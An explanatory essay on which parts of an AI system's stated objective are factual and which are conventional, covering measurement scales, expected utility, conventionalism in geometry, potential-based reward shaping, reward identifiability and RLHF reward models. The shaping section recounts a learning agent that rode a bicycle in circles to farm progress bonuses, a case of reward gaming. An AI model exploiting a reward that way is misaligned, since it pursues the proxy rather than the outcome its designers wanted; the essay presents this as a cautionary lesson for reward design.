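# Which parts of an AI system's objective are factual and which are merely conventional

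## Objectives, numbers and conventions: the background

An AI system's objective is whatever people say the system pursues, in whatever form they write it. Engineers who train a system usually write a reward function, which gives a number to each step the system takes in its environment. Decision theorists write a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the system prefers the option with the higher expected number. Someone describing a chatbot may list its values. Many such descriptions can fit the same system equally well, so some features of a stated objective are facts about the system and others only reflect how someone wrote it down.

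Suppose a research team reports that a language model values one outcome twice as much as another, citing figures of 4 and 2. Whether this claim can be true depends on the type of scale the figures lie on, which is easiest to see with a thermometer.

### When "twice as much" means something

In Celsius, a temperature of 20 degrees is double the number for 10 degrees. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36. The warmer day seems "twice as hot" in Celsius only because that scale puts zero at the freezing point of water, which is not an absence of temperature.

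The ratio of two temperature differences, unlike the ratio of two temperatures, is the same in Fahrenheit and Celsius. *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) gives the example of three days with maximum temperatures of 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, or 15.56, 26.11 and 37.20 degrees Celsius. The temperature rises by 19 and then 20 degrees Fahrenheit, or 10.55 and then 11.09 degrees Celsius, and the ratio of the two rises is 0.95 on both scales. To convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, one multiplies by 9/5 and adds 32. Subtracting one reading from another removes the 32, and dividing one difference by another removes the 9/5.

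From cases like these Suppes and Zinnes drew a general rule. A numerical statement is meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible change of scale, where an admissible change is one that loses none of the information the measurement carried. Which changes are admissible depends on the quantity. The psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales on this basis in the 1940s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the types that matter here:

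| Scale | Admissible changes | What survives them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | None | Every number | Counting people in a room |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Ratios | Length, mass |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding any constant | Ratios of differences | Celsius temperature |
| Ordinal | Anything that keeps the order | Order only | Mohs scale of mineral hardness |

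Meaningful statements can be false. *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement* quotes an example from the measurement theorist Roberts, in which someone claims to weigh more than the elephant in the zoo. The claim is meaningful because it is false in kilograms, pounds and every other acceptable unit.

The rule applies to whole statements, not to operations such as addition. On an interval scale, "The maximum temperatures of two days add up to more than that of a third day" fails the test because it is true for readings of 1, 2 and 2 but false after we subtract 1 from each. "The average maximum in January was higher than in February" passes, even though computing an average involves adding temperatures. Expected utility is also an average, so an interval scale is enough for decision theory.

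Whether something is factual or conventional always depends on which changes count as admissible, and people can be wrong about that. Suppes and Zinnes argue that if the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius were not arbitrary, some meteorological experiment could distinguish them, and that the absurdity of looking for one is evidence that the choice is arbitrary. That seems right for those two scales. But temperature also has a zero that nobody chose, the zero of the Kelvin scale, which physicists found long after people began using thermometers. The two days above are about 283 and 293 kelvins, so the ratio of their temperatures, about 1.04, does not depend on convention. Anyone who calls the zero of a utility or a reward conventional assumes that no comparable discovery will be made.

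Dzhafarov also objects to the rule itself. In *Empirical Meaningfulness, Measurement-Dependent Constants, and Dimensional Analysis*, he argues that any unambiguous statement that fails the test can be rewritten to pass it by spelling out the constants that vary with the choice of scale. For example, "Today is twice as hot as yesterday, in Celsius" becomes "today is twice as far above the freezing point of water as yesterday was", which is a ratio of differences and holds on any thermometer. Calling a statement "meaningless" is therefore a milder criticism than it sounds. The rule is still useful for spotting claims with a missing reference point, and the research team's "twice as much" looks very much like one of them.

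### Rewards, returns and policies

Much of the mathematics of AI objectives comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical feedback on its actions. At each step, the environment is in some state s, the system takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′, sometimes partly by chance. The reward function R gives that step a number, the reward R(s, a, s′).

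Picture a robot that carries parcels through a warehouse. The state is the robot's position together with whether it is holding a parcel, the actions are movements, and the reward is 1 for the step on which the robot delivers a parcel and 0 for every other step. What the robot's designers want it to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards along a whole course of events, with later rewards counted for less. A number between 0 and 1, the discount factor γ, sets how much less:

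return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ at 0.9, a delivery on the third step is worth 0.81 and a delivery on the tenth step about 0.39. The robot therefore does better by hurrying, even though the reward function contains nothing about speed. The discount factor thus determines part of what an observer would call the robot's objective.

A policy is a rule saying what the system does, or with what probability, in each state. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on expected return, which is the average return over all possible courses of events, weighted by their probabilities. If the designers raise the robot's reward from 1 per parcel to 2, every return doubles, but the ranking of policies stays the same, and so do the optimal policies. Nobody watching the warehouse could tell which figure the designers had used. Far less obvious changes to the reward also preserve the optimal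 policies. One of them, potential shaping, can do so while altering the reward of nearly every step.

The return assigns one number to a whole course of events, much as a utility function assigns one to each outcome. The older question of how much of a utility number is factual and how much is conventional therefore applies to the return as well.

### What choices fix about utility

At the start of the twentieth century, the economist Vilfredo Pareto and other ordinalists held that only the order of utilities was factual. A person who picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk shows how they rank the three drinks. Utilities of 3 for tea, 2 for coffee and 1 for milk fit those choices, and so do 100, 0 and −8.

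If the ordinalists were right that only the order of utilities is meaningful, the standard rule for choosing under uncertainty, to take the option with the highest expected utility, would fail because its answer could depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Suppose the same person can have either a cup of coffee or a coin flip between tea and milk. If the utilities of tea, coffee and milk are 3, 2 and 1, the coin flip has an expected utility of 2 and ties with coffee. If they are 100, 0 and −8, the coin flip has an expected utility of 46 and beats coffee. Both sets of numbers rank the drinks in the same order, but they give different answers about gambles on them.

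Frank Ramsey saw in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more than the order of a person's preferences, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version of the idea in 1944. Schwarz sets out their method step by step. It starts with two outcomes, a and b, where the person prefers b to a, and gives them utilities 0 and 1. These two numbers are arbitrary, like the numbers a thermometer scale assigns to the freezing and boiling points of water. The utility of an outcome c that ranks between a and b is found by looking for a lottery between a and b that the person considers as good as c. If a one-in-five chance of b, and otherwise a, is as good as c for certain, then c has utility 1/5. If c ranks above b, the lottery is between a and c instead, and it is compared with b. If b for certain is as good as a fair coin flip between a and c, then c has utility 2.

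The method works only for preferences that are orderly enough. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that it works exactly when the preferences meet a list of conditions, which in Schwarz's version runs as follows:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: preferring A to B and B to C goes with preferring A to C, and likewise for indifference.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is better than B without being as good as the best of the three, and some other lottery is worse than B without being as bad as the worst.
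- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, does not reverse their order.
- Reduction: only the final odds of each outcome matter, however many stages the lottery has.

Some agents have no utility function. Schwarz describes a man who would choose Rome over the mountains, staying at home over Rome, and the mountains over staying at home. Because these preferences are circular, no assignment of numbers fits them. So whether a system has a utility function at all is a factual question, and it comes before any question about the function's values.

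Von Neumann and Morgenstern also proved that the utility function of an agent that meets the conditions is unique up to positive affine transformation. This means that if U and U′ both represent the agent's preferences over lotteries by their expected values, then U = xU′ + y, where x and y are constants and x is greater than zero. Every transformation of that form also gives a function that represents the same preferences, so utility is measured on an interval scale, as temperature is in degrees Celsius.

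Return now to the model whose values the team put at 4 and 2, and let a further outcome have utility 0. Adding 10 to everything gives a description that is just as correct:

| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C | A divided by B | (A − B) divided by (B − C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original utilities | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| After adding 10 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 1.17 | 1 |

On the new figures, one outcome is no longer worth "twice as much" as another, but the ratio of differences is still 1. The ratio is 1 because the model is indifferent between B for certain and a fair coin flip between A and C. The flip has an expected utility of 2 on the original figures and 12 on the new ones, which is also B's utility in each case. If the utilities had been 4, 1 and 0, the order would be the same but the model would prefer the coin flip to B, so the position of the middle number is not a convention.

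Multiplying the utilities changes the gaps between them. Tripling the original figures gives 12, 6 and 0, which keeps the ratio of A to B but widens the gap from 2 units to 6. "The model prefers A to B by 2 units" is therefore as dependent on convention as "twice as much". Comparing two separately fitted utility functions also can't by itself show that one model cares about A more than another does, because anyone may stretch one scale and leave the other alone. The same limits apply to utilities that researchers fit to a language model's answers, to the extent that those answers support an interval scale.

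The theorem is compatible with different views of what a utility function is. The function might only summarise a pattern of choices, or it might represent an inner state that causes them. A third view is that only the features shared by all the equivalent functions are real.

### Convention in geometry

Philosophers met the problem earlier in physics, over the shape of space. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians had built geometries that contradict Euclid's but are just as consistent. In Lobachevsky's, the angles of a triangle always add up to less than two right angles. Poincaré (1902), in *Non-Euclidean geometries*, argued that asking which geometry is true is as meaningless as asking whether the metric system is true. He supported this with a kind of dictionary. If "plane" is read as a certain kind of sphere, "line" as a certain kind of circle, and "distance" as a certain logarithm,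 every theorem of Lobachevsky's becomes a theorem of ordinary geometry. Poincaré concluded that the axioms of geometry are definitions in disguise, and that one geometry can only be more convenient than another. But in the introduction to *Science and Hypothesis*, the book that contains the chapter, he insists that these conventions "are not arbitrary".

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach located the convention more exactly. In *The Philosophy of Space & Time* (1957), the English edition of a German book from the 1920s, he imagines a huge glass surface, flat except for a hemispherical hump in the middle, above an opaque flat plane. Light from above casts the shadow of everything on the glass onto the plane. People live on both surfaces and measure them with rods. On the plane, an undetectable force stretches or shrinks every object, including the rods, to match the shadows of the rods on the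 glass. The people on the plane therefore get the same measurements as the people on the glass and conclude that their surface also has a hump. Heat would be detectable because it expands copper and wood by different amounts, but this force affects all materials equally and no wall blocks it.

Reichenbach argues that the question of whether the people on the plane are mistaken is incomplete. Before anyone can compare lengths in different places, someone has to define equal length by tying it to a physical thing, for example by stipulating that a solid rod keeps its length when moved. He calls such a stipulation a coordinative definition. No experiment can confirm it, because every experiment on lengths relies on it or on a substitute. Once it is in place, though, the shape of the surface can be measured. Reichenbach disagrees with Poincaré on this point in *The Philosophical Significance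 of the Theory of Relativity*. He holds that a geometry on its own is arbitrary, but a geometry together with its definition of equal length is true or false of the physical world, just as "Chicago is to the left of New York" becomes a fact when one adds "seen from Washington".

Utility follows the same pattern. Once someone stipulates a zero and a unit, the agent's choices determine every other number. The choice of numerical structure is a further stipulation, and an easy one to miss. As Wolff (2023) stresses in *The Philosophical Significance of the Representational Theory of Measurement*, uniqueness theorems cover only changes that keep the same numerical structure, and the same facts can often be represented with a different one, such as multiplication in place of addition. For example, if A, B and C have utilities 4, 2 and 0, we can replace each number with 2 raised to that power, which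 gives 16, 4 and 1, and value a fair coin flip by multiplying the two numbers and taking the square root instead of by averaging. The flip between A and C is then worth 4, the same as B, so the agent is still indifferent between them, and every other choice also comes out as before. But the ratio of differences is now (16 − 4) divided by (4 − 1), which is 4 instead of 1. The statement that A exceeds B by exactly as much as B exceeds C therefore depends on the decision to combine utilities by averaging.

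In von Neumann's method, that decision works as a definition of utility. A researcher who could read utilities off a system in some other way, perhaps from its internal workings, could instead treat it as a hypothesis about how agents choose, and test it. The American philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that there is always an answer to whether a statement is a definition or a hypothesis. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) attacked the belief in a fundamental divide between truths that rest on meaning alone and truths that rest on fact. In an essay in *The Ways of Paradox, and Other Essays*, he described inherited knowledge as "a pale gray lore, black with fact and white with convention", and said he had found no good reason to think that any thread in it was wholly fact or wholly convention.

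This view is hard to resist for theories as a whole, but it doesn't hold for every choice of unit. Whether we call a room 21 feet long or 7 yards long is clearly a matter of convention. Quine himself wrote in 1986 that ordinary stipulation is "unproblematic as a source of truth" (quoted in a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Themes of Quine's Philosophy*).

### Redundancy and underdetermination

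The room is Reichenbach's own example of two descriptions that state the same fact. He contrasts it with several curves drawn through the same points on a graph. The curves all fit the data but differ between the points, so at most one can be right.

Feet and yards are a case of redundancy, in which two descriptions differ but what they describe is the same. The curves are a case of underdetermination, in which the difference is real but the evidence at hand is not enough to detect it. More measurements will eventually distinguish the curves, but none could distinguish 21 feet from 7 yards. Physicists call redundancy in their own theories gauge redundancy, and they build it into the mathematics on purpose.

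Stated objectives can show both redundancy and underdetermination. Changing the warehouse robot's reward from 1 to 2 per parcel is an example of redundancy, at least as far as its optimal behaviour goes. To see underdetermination, suppose that engineers watch a trained robot for a month, and every day it follows a painted lane to the loading dock. One engineer describes its objective as getting parcels to the dock, and another describes it as staying on the painted lane. Both descriptions fit everything the robot has done. If someone repaints the lane so that it leads to the car park, the engineers will expect different behaviour, and at least one of them will be wrong. An analyst who treated their disagreement as a matter of wording would not foresee that the robot might take parcels to the car park. The opposite error, treating a conventional difference as factual, is less serious but wastes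 effort, as when someone runs experiments to find out whether a parcel is "really" worth 1 or 2 to the robot.

Sometimes people cannot agree whether a difference is factual or conventional. Reichenbach treated the flat plane with its hidden force and the humped surface without one as equivalent descriptions. A realist about length, who thinks lengths are what they are whatever rule people use to compare them, can reply that the people on the plane have a false belief they can never correct. The same dispute arises over objectives when two reward functions lead to identical behaviour in every possible environment and someone asks which one the system is computing.

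## Changes to a reward that leave behaviour the same

Doubling the warehouse robot's reward doubles every return, so the best policy stays best. Potential shaping also keeps the best policy best, even though it raises some rewards and lowers others, sometimes turning a reward into a penalty. The method grew out of the practical problem of learning from rare rewards. A robot that earns 1 for a delivery and 0 for everything else may wander about for a long time before it earns anything it can learn from. Engineers therefore like to add small rewards for progress, but a careless choice of these can change which policy is best.

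In the standard cautionary example, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) described rewarding a learning system for riding a bicycle towards a goal without punishing it for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point, 20 to 50 metres in radius. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), reduce the case to a row of positions with no discounting, where each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. With a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forwards gives 2 and a step back gives −1. The cyclist therefore gains 1 each time it goes forwards and back, and repeating this for ever earns more than collecting 100 once.

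Taking the bonus back when the cyclist retreats fixes this. If a step back subtracts an extra 3, going forwards and back lowers the total reward by 2, as it did before the bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that a general version of this fix always works.

### Why potential shaping works

Give every state a number, its potential, written Φ(s). Potential shaping adds to the reward of each step the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the present one:

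R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potentials can be any numbers, as long as they stay within some bounds and are 0 in every state where the task ends.

Consider a trajectory, meaning one whole course of states and actions, that runs through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The return discounts later rewards, so the three added terms contribute:

- first step: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- second step: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
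- third step: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

Each state in the middle appears twice, once with a plus sign when the system arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves. The discounting makes the two amounts equal, so they cancel. What remains is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀), or γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T steps. If the task ends at s_T, that state's potential is 0. If the task never ends, γᵀ shrinks towards 0 and takes the bounded potential with it. In both cases:

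new return = old return − Φ(s₀)

The system can't choose its starting state, s₀, so every policy's expected return from s₀ shifts by the same amount. The ranking of policies and the gaps between their returns therefore stay the same, and a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal by the same margin. Since this holds for any starting state, the best action in every state also stays the same.

The proof in Klassen's slides takes another route and gives slightly more detail. It uses Q-values, where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

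Q(s, a) = expected value of [R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets. The result is:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = expected value of [R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

Q − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, so the Q-values of the shaped task are the original ones minus Φ(s). Shaping changes the value of every action available in a state by the same amount, so the best action remains the best.

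### Two routes to the end

A small task shows how much the rewards can change. From A, the system can go straight to the end for a reward of 5, or go to B for 0 and then to the end for 8. With a discount factor of 0.9, the direct route has a return of 5 and the route through B has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so the system should go through B.

| Reward function | A to end | A to B | B to end | Return, direct | Return, through B |
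|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 7.2 |
| Shaped, potentials 2 at A and 10 at B | 3 | 7 | −2 | 3 | 5.2 |
| Shaped, potentials 7.2 at A and 8 at B | −2.2 | 0 | 0 | −2.2 | 0 |
| Original with −10 on every step | −5 | −10 | −2 | −5 | −11.8 |

With potentials of 2 at A, 10 at B and 0 at the end, the step from A to B earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, and the step from B to the end earns 8 − 10 = −2. Both returns fall by 2, the potential of A, so the better choice stays the same. Someone who read only the new rewards would conclude that the designers wanted the system to reach B and then punished it for finishing, although finishing from B earns the most of any step under the original reward.

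The third row uses the best return available from each state as that state's potential. Ng and colleagues suggested this choice because it makes learning easy. Every correct step now earns 0, and the one mistake earns −2.2, which is how much worse the direct route is. The original rewards describe a system pursuing two prizes of different sizes and the new ones describe a system avoiding an error, but both rank policies in the same order with the same gaps between them.

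The choice flips in the last row, which is not a case of shaping. The direct route incurs the extra penalty of 10 once, while the route through B incurs it twice, for a discounted total of 10 + 9 = 19. The rule that one can add a constant to all of an agent's utilities applies here to returns, not to single-step rewards, because adding a constant to every reward changes returns by different amounts when trajectories differ in length.

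The −10 would therefore be harmless if the task never ended, because every trajectory would lose 10 at every step, for a total of 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 100. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that in endless tasks a constant added to every step is a special case of potential shaping, with the same potential everywhere. In a task that ends, the final step has to subtract the full 100. Potentials of 100 at A and B and 0 at the end take 10 off the step from A to B and 100 off each final step. The returns become −95 and −92.8, and the route through B is again ahead by 2.2.

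Positive constants cause the opposite problem. *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, a 2026 paper on reward functions that language models write, warns that repeated per-step bonuses can make it worthwhile to delay finishing. The paper also notes that the rewards in its own experiments lack the potential form, so they are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

### What the converse rules out

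Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021) restates in full. For any added reward that does not have the potential form, there are some environment and some original reward for which no policy that is optimal with the addition is optimal without it. People often take the converse to be stronger than this.

The theorem shows that each such addition changes the best behaviour in at least one environment, but not necessarily in the one at hand. In the two-route task, adding −1 to every step gives returns of 4 and 5.3, and the system still goes through B. Any constant above about −2.44 leaves that choice unchanged. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) makes the same point that only potential terms are safe for all environments, but many other additions are safe for some. How much of a reward function is conventional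 therefore depends on how many environments the description has to cover. An engineer who knows nothing about the environment can be sure only that potential terms are safe, but one who knows it exactly can safely use other additions too.

Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that potentials can change during the task without changing which policies are optimal. Bahrpeyma explains that the potentials still cancel as long as the number added on arriving in a state is the number subtracted on leaving it. Potentials that depend on the action as well as the state are riskier, because they shift the Q-values of different actions in one state by different amounts, which can change their order. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that such potentials guarantee the original optimal policies only if one removes them from the learned Q-values afterwards.

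### The same best policy, a different training run

Everything so far concerns which policies are optimal, not how a system learns one. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning without limit, because it can lead the system to explore the wrong places.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives an example from a navigation task with lava. The potential rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, in proportion to the straight-line distance covered. But touching the lava also ends the task, so the potential there must be 0 too. Halfway to the goal, a step forwards earns a shaping reward of at most 0.12, while a step into the lava earns 0.5. Over a whole trajectory, the shaping rewards have the same discounted total whether the system ends in the lava or at the goal, so only the task's own reward separates the two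 outcomes. The larger immediate reward does not draw a system that plans correctly into the lava, but it may well mislead one that has rarely reached the goal and has not yet learned the value of its later steps.

The proof has a small gap when applied to the same task. Training runs stop after 324 steps even if nothing has happened, and the state where a run stops may not have potential 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the leftover term can be as large as 4% of the largest potential.

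Shaping can also speed up learning. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) used a system's current estimate of each state's value as the potential, and found faster training across a set of 40 Atari games. Two later papers apply the idea to language-model agents, which take many actions before anyone can judge the outcome. *PGPO* (2026) estimates potentials from groups of attempts and uses the differences between potentials to decide which steps deserve credit. *TACO* (2026) does something similar for agents that use tools, but states that Ng and colleagues' theorem only motivates the method, because the potentials are approximate and the method rescales rewards across whole groups of attempts.

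So two reward functions can describe a finished system equally well and still affect its training differently, though sometimes even the training is the same. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with Q-values equal to the potentials. The two make the same updates throughout learning. An observer could say that the first learner has a richer reward or that it has more optimistic starting expectations, and both accounts would predict the same actions at every stage. The equivalence covers simple learners that keep a separate entry for each state and action and choose actions by comparing their values. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming it for neural networks, where the choice between reward and starting point may well make a difference.

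### More freedom in a known environment

Three further kinds of change leave behaviour the same in a fixed and known environment. One is positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive constant, as in doubling the robot's reward.

Successor redistribution moves reward among the possible next states of an action while its expected reward stays the same. Suppose the warehouse robot drops a parcel down a chute that leads to bin 1 or bin 2 with equal probability, and earns 1 either way. A reward of 2 for bin 1 and 0 for bin 2 has the same expected value, and so do rewards of 100 and −98. Formally, R₁ and R₂ are related in this way if, for every state s and action a:

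expected value of R₁(s, a, s′) = expected value of R₂(s, a, s′)

The robot can't influence which bin the parcel lands in, so an expected-return maximiser has no reason to act differently. Even if its rewards are 100 and −98, nothing it does in this warehouse supports saying that it loves bin 1 and hates bin 2. Successor redistribution also allows any reward for a step that can never happen, because that step has probability zero. If the chute's odds changed, the rewards would no longer be equivalent. Redistribution is also possible only if rewards may depend on the next state, not just on the current state and action.

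The widest class contains potential shaping, positive scaling and successor redistribution as special cases. An optimality-preserving transformation is any change that keeps exactly the same actions optimal in every state. Skalse and colleagues define it with a function Ψ that gives each state a new value. R₂ is an optimality-preserving transformation of R₁ if some Ψ satisfies, for every state and action:

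expected value of [R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for the actions that were optimal under R₁ and for no others. One can read this as a recipe. Choose the values of the states freely, set the rewards of optimal actions so that they exactly achieve those values, and let every other action fall short by any amount.

If we choose a value of 1 for both A and B in the two-route task, the step from B to the end must earn 1, and the step from A to B must earn 0.1, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1. The direct route may earn anything below 1. A reward of 0.99 makes it almost as good as the route through B, and a reward of −1,000 makes it far worse, but an optimal system avoids it in both cases, so someone who sees only optimal behaviour can't tell how big the gap between the routes is. Potential shaping would have kept that gap at 2.2.

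### What each kind of evidence fixes

Other evidence may narrow down the reward more than optimal behaviour does. Researchers infer rewards from several sources, such as demonstrations of a task or people's judgements about which of two trajectories is better. Skalse and colleagues worked out how much each source could determine at best, assuming a known environment, unlimited data, and data that arise in the way the learning method supposes. Anything a source leaves undetermined under these conditions can never be determined from that source alone.

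Two of their sources involve mistakes. A Boltzmann-rational agent usually takes the best action but sometimes takes a worse one, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. The probability of each action is proportional to exp(β × advantage), where the advantage is the action's Q-value minus that of the best action and β sets how reliable the agent is. Noisy comparisons follow the same pattern. A person who compares trajectories with returns G₁ and G₂ prefers the first with probability:

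exp(βG₁) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂))

In noiseless comparisons, the person always picks the trajectory with the higher return. In lotteries, the person compares gambles over trajectories by their expected returns. Comparisons can be between whole trajectories from a starting state or between fragments, which can begin anywhere and be as short as one step or none.

| What researchers observe | What it leaves open | Fixes the unit of reward? |
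|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | Every optimality-preserving transformation | No |
| Boltzmann-rational policy | Potential shaping and successor redistribution | Yes, if β is known |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Only the rewards of impossible steps | Yes, if β is known |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with one potential shared by all starting states; rewards of unreachable steps | Yes, if β is known |
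| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Positive scaling and rewards of impossible steps; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of rewards and keeps zero at zero | No |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least positive scaling, potential shaping with one potential shared by all starting states, and rewards of unreachable steps; the full extent is unknown | No |
| Preferences over lotteries of whole trajectories | Positive scaling, potential shaping with one potential shared by all starting states, and rewards of unreachable steps | No |

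The row for optimal policies assumes that the agent takes every optimal action at least sometimes, so an action it never takes must be worse than the ones it does take. Without that assumption, a reward of zero for everything would fit any behaviour, since all actions would be equally good.

The condition on β in the last column matters because β appears in both formulas only multiplied by the reward. An agent with doubled rewards and half the reliability therefore makes exactly the same mistakes. Unless researchers know β from another source, the unit of reward is as arbitrary as the unit of utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory.

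The row for lotteries restates their theorem, with the return as the utility of a trajectory. Multiplying all returns by a positive constant is the same as multiplying all rewards by it, and adding a constant to all returns is the same as potential shaping in which every starting state has the same potential. The starting states need equal potentials because shaping would otherwise change how trajectories with different starts compare. Other states can have any potential, because those potentials cancel.

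Noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones because the frequency of mistakes depends on the size of the gap between returns. Suppose someone compares the two routes from A, with returns of 7.2 and 5. Without noise, the person prefers the route through B every time, and would do so if the returns were 5.01 and 5, or 500 and 5, so the answers give only the order. With noise and β equal to 1, the person prefers it about 90% of the time. If the gap were 4.4 instead of 2.2, the figure would be nearly 99%.

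Noisy comparisons of fragments go further and distinguish a reward from versions of it changed by potential shaping. Suppose a person compares a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is 0. The reward of the step is the log of the odds that the person prefers it, divided by β. With β at 1, the person would prefer finishing from B to the empty fragment more than 99.9% of the time if the reward for that step were 8, but only about 12% of the time if it were the shaped reward of −2. The answers therefore distinguish a prize from a punishment, which no amount of watching the agent could do.

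That result deserves some suspicion, though, because it assumes that people judge a step entirely by its own reward and ignore where it leads, which is a strange way to judge a step. It also assumes that their errors follow the formula exactly. If people made mistakes in a flat 10% of comparisons, whatever the gap, the frequencies would give only the order. Skalse and colleagues say that the result relies on this precise form of noise, and that real demonstrators and judges rarely fit such models. So the table describes what data would determine if the assumptions about the person were right, and checking those assumptions is a separate problem.

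### Ordering the sources by ambiguity

The catalogue also lets us rank data sources by ambiguity. One source is no more ambiguous than another if any two reward functions that produce the same data in the first also produce the same data in the second. Noisy comparisons of fragments are less ambiguous than noisy comparisons of whole trajectories, which are less ambiguous than preferences over lotteries. Anything computed from a source is at least as ambiguous as the source, because a calculation can't add information about the reward.

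Some pairs of data sources can't be ranked by ambiguity, because each source fixes something the other leaves open. Preferences over lotteries fix how an action's reward divides among its possible results, apart from shaping, but leave the unit of reward open, while the behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational agent with a known β fixes the unit but not the division. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such sources always fixes more than either does alone, which gives researchers a reason to collect different kinds of data instead of more of the same kind.

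The ranking also helps to show whether an ambiguity in the reward matters, which depends on what the reward is for. Someone who only wants to compute an optimal policy for the same environment can tolerate nearly all of the ambiguity in the table, since optimal behaviour depends on so little of the reward. The exception is the ambiguity left by noiseless comparisons, which give only the order of returns. As with tea, coffee and milk, the order is not enough when chance plays a part, so a reward function learned from these comparisons can rank the wrong gamble highest even after unlimited data.

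### Reward models for language models

Companies that train language models use comparisons on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two responses to a prompt and say which is better. Engineers fit a reward model, usually a neural network, to these judgements, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The usual assumption about the judgements is the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same form as the noisy comparisons above. If r(x, y) is the reward of response y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is:

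exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)))

Only the difference between the two rewards matters, as textbooks such as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explain. If two responses score 3 and 1, the first has an 88% chance of being preferred, and the same is true if they score 103 and 101. The amount added can differ from prompt to prompt, because people compare responses only to the same prompt. Adding any function of the prompt to a reward model's scores therefore leaves every comparison the same. For example, one can add 100 to the score of every response to a request for a poem and subtract 50 from the score of every response to a coding question.

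This is potential shaping in a task with one step. The prompt is the starting state, the response is the action, and adding f(x) to the reward is the same as giving the prompt a potential of −f(x). More changes to the reward are possible here than in the table's entry for comparisons of whole trajectories. There, people also compared trajectories with different starting states, so all starting states had to share one potential.

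*ResponseRank* (2025) states that comparisons fix a reward model's scores up to one shared constant only if chains of comparisons connect all the items. If people compared poems with poems and code with code but never one with the other, the data don't support a claim that the model rates a poem above a piece of code, even though the network gives both a number.

Whether a reward exists at all is a separate question. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that Bradley–Terry scores fit a set of preference probabilities exactly only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. For example, if the log-odds of preferring the first response to the second are 1, and the log-odds of preferring the second to the third are also 1, then the log-odds of preferring the third to the first must be −2. If people's choices violate this condition, no set of scores represents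 them exactly.

A habit of favouring concise or familiar-looking answers can pass the test perfectly and still end up in the scores as if it were a considered judgement of quality. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* finds that comparisons alone can't separate what people value from what they notice and what they choose by default. Unlike a constant added to every response's score, this difference is real, even though the data don't reveal it.

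The trained language model doesn't depend on the prompt's added amount either. Engineers usually train it to maximise reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, the reference model. They measure drift by the KL divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are identical and grows as they come apart. With λ for the weight of the penalty, the best policy has a known form:

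π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

Here π_ref(y | x) is the reference model's probability of giving response y to prompt x, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. Adding f(x) to every reward multiplies both the exponential and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/λ), so the factors cancel. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability, their rewards are 3 and 1, and λ is 2. The best policy gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%, and these stay the same if the rewards are 103 and 101. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) extends this result to a broad family of other measures of drift.

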